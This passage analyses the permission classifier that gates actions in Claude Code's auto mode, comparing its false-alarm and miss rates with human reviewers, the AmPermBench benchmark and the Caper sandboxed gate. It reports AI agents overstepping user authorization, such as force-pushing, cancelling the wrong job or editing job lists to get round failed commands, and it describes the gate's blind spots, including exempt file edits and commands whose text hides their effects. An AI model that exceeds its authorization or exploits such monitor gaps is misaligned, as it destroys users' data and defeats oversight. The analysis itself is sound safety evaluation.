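Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It then lets through actions that only read, such as file searches, and most edits to files inside the project folder, since users can review those through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

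Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, but narrower rules stay in force. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through without review. A setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds a short wait to each.

### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

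The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the classifier's decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

In the first stage, the model answers yes or no, in a single token, to whether the action should be blocked, and it is told to err toward blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the second stage gives the model the same input but asks it to reason before deciding, and the pipeline blocks the action only if the model again decides to block. Because the second stage can only overturn blocks, the pipeline has fewer false alarms and more misses than the first stage alone.

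Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions are real cases where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also clears about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions and 4% of those on data leaks.

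The first stage alone and the full pipeline are two operating points. On a day with 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the first stage alone would block about 850 safe actions and miss one or two harmful ones. The full pipeline would block about 40 safe actions and miss three or four harmful ones. It avoids roughly 390 false blocks for each additional harmful action it lets through, so the choice depends on whether one miss is worse than 390 false blocks.

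AUROC doesn't help answer that question. For a signal that outputs only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of safe actions that pass. On the overeager actions, the first stage scores higher, at 0.925 to the full pipeline's 0.913, even though it blocks one safe call in twelve. On the data leaks, the full pipeline scores higher, at 0.970 to 0.949. If we instead treat the two versions as points on a single ROC curve, they have the same AUROC, so it can't be used to choose between them.

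The second stage also seems to do more than apply a stricter threshold. If the first stage's scores followed normal curves of equal spread, raising its threshold until only 0.4% of safe calls were flagged would leave a detection rate of about 59%, well below the pipeline's 83%. That estimate is rough because it starts from a miss rate measured on 52 actions.

### Ten thousand ordinary calls and 52 harmful ones

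The false-alarm rate of 0.4% was measured on 10,000 calls. If those calls were independent, the confidence interval would be about 0.3% to 0.5%, but calls from the same session are probably related, which would make the interval somewhat wider. All the calls came from Anthropic employees, and the rate may be higher elsewhere. By default, only the current project and its configured remote repositories count as trusted, so the classifier can block routine work, such as pushing to another of a company's repositories, until someone lists that destination as trusted.

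The miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives the 17% a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure in the post, but it may have averaged several runs or weighted the cases.

The true miss rates are probably higher than those measured on the 52 cases, for two more reasons. Anthropic tuned the first stage on these cases and also used them to compare designs. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any deletion that looked harmless and went unnoticed, and harmful mispredictions are likely to look harmless.

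In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version that helped more than it hurt. It also tested a classifier that received only the tool calls. That classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

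### What a false block costs

In earlier sections, reviewers' available hours determined the false-alarm budget. In auto mode, no person reviews a blocked action at first. The agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and it usually finds one. Anthropic says this makes false positives "survivable", because each one leads to only a single retry.

At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session of 200 independent calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block. If every block ended the session, that rate would be far too high.

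The same argument could justify a looser budget. If a retry takes 30 seconds, 390 false blocks take up a little over three hours of the agent's time, a small loss compared with losing a production database. That figure assumes that one action in 500 is harmful. If one in 5,000 were harmful, there would be about 3,900 false blocks, taking more than 30 hours, so the right budget also depends on a base rate that Anthropic doesn't publish.

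After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. With the first stage alone, a run of 200 safe calls would average 17 false blocks, and roughly a third of such runs would reach one of the limits if the blocks were independent. With the full pipeline, three independent false blocks in a row would occur about once in 15 million attempts. So when three blocks do occur in a row, either the agent is persisting with something dangerous or the classifier is repeating the same mistake. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's product documentation, repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure.

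The harm a false block does can change even when the classifier stays the same. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task, though a false block on an essential step may still leave the task unfinished.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial, right or wrong. If each call independently had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session would need only 26 calls to have a 10% chance of at least one. Gusto's sessions may have few calls that reach the classifier, or its false blocks may be concentrated in a few sessions.

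### The August test against human reviewers

Anthropic published the Gusto figure in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on most of its plans. The same article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester was shown a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission prompt. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110.

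As the testers tired, they refused fewer of the dangerous commands, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all prompts, and since most prompts concern safe commands, their false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. So a typical person clicking through prompts has perhaps a 3% false-alarm rate and a 14% detection rate, both worse than auto mode's. The two figures come from different groups of people, and neither describes someone who reads every command. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person.

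Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with the 89%, so the operating point is incomplete. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The figure also isn't evidence of progress since March, when detection was 83%, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than an overeager one. The article doesn't give the number of different commands behind the 1,053 trials either. If many testers saw the same few, the trials provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In a comment with the same title as the article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation.

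A second result in the August article also lacks false-alarm rates. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, after which its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Simply making the classifier quicker to block would also lower the miss rate. Anthropic mainly gave it more information, such as whether a repository is public, so it probably did get better at telling attacks from safe work, but confirming that would require the false-alarm rates from before and after the change.

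### AmPermBench: 81% missed

The least favorable results come from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. These researchers, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests whose wording leaves open exactly what the agent may touch. The agent has to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request says that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Fixed rules determine which targets the request covers, and an action is unsafe if it affects any other. Ji and colleagues ran the tests in April 2026 and examined 253 actions that changed something:

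| Actions | Unsafe | Missed | Safe | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The exempt edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate would still have been about 70% if the classifier had reviewed them and done as well as it did on the other actions. There were so many of these edits partly because the simulation keeps its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and the agent edited the list when it couldn't find the usual command. On a real cluster, deleting a line from a local file wouldn't cancel anyone's job. The loophole is more realistic for companies that manage their servers through configuration files, where an edit can later take effect on live systems.

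The difficulty of the cases matters more. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs whose names differ only in the last letter. The evidence that would distinguish them, such as who owns each job, is in the tool outputs, which the classifier never receives. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases at the boundary of what the user had authorized. That caution is fair, but Anthropic's examples of what auto mode is designed to block also include vague requests to clean up branches or cancel a job.

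The false-alarm rates differ partly because Anthropic and AmPermBench define false alarms differently. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent picks for itself is unauthorized until the user names it. If the agent looks up the job for ticket 4812 and cancels the right one, blocking the cancellation follows Anthropic's policy but counts as a false alarm in AmPermBench.

The gate blocked 19.0% of unsafe actions and 19.8% of safe ones, so over the whole benchmark it did no better than blocking at random. Its performance varied by task. On job cancellation it did far better than chance, blocking 15 of 32 unsafe actions and 6 of 57 safe ones. On the removal of stored files it blocked only 6 of 84 unsafe actions, and on service restarts it blocked 13 of 40 safe ones, some of which were repeated attempts at the same blocked command. Between low-risk and high-risk settings, detection rose from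 12% to 25%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

The benchmark used one agent model, ran each request once and relied on a language model to label the actions, although a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model and given it more context, so the rates may differ now.

### Commands whose text looks harmless

Auto mode's main weakness as a protection against harmful mispredictions is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files. A settings file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

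Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a safe twin that has the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no gate. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. The difference in harm is nine tasks and may be due to chance or to differences in the software around the agent. The test used a GPT-5.6 model as the classifier, so these rates don't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier.

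The paper's gate, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, sends a language model a report of what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects the changes. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier and used the same models, harm fell to 6.9% and false blocks fell to 2.0%.

A further comparison bears directly on gates that rely on forecasts. Wu and colleagues gave the approving model either the observed effects of a command or a prediction of them, which the same model had made from the command and the files it refers to:

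| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also the predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the gate used predictions instead of observations, it prevented at least as much harm but stopped three in five safe tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the uncertainty that remains after a prediction. Prevented harm alone would favor the predictions, but an operator with a false-alarm budget of a few percent could use only the observations.

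Auto mode now has some protection of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for any and passes the result to the classifier. It also blocks certain sweeping deletions by default if the conversation doesn't establish which folder they would delete. This is the closest the gate comes to acting on uncertainty. Running a command first in the isolated copy reveals more, but only about effects that stay inside the copy. If an agent asks a hosting provider to delete a storage volume, Caper can report the attempted connection but can't show what the deletion would destroy.
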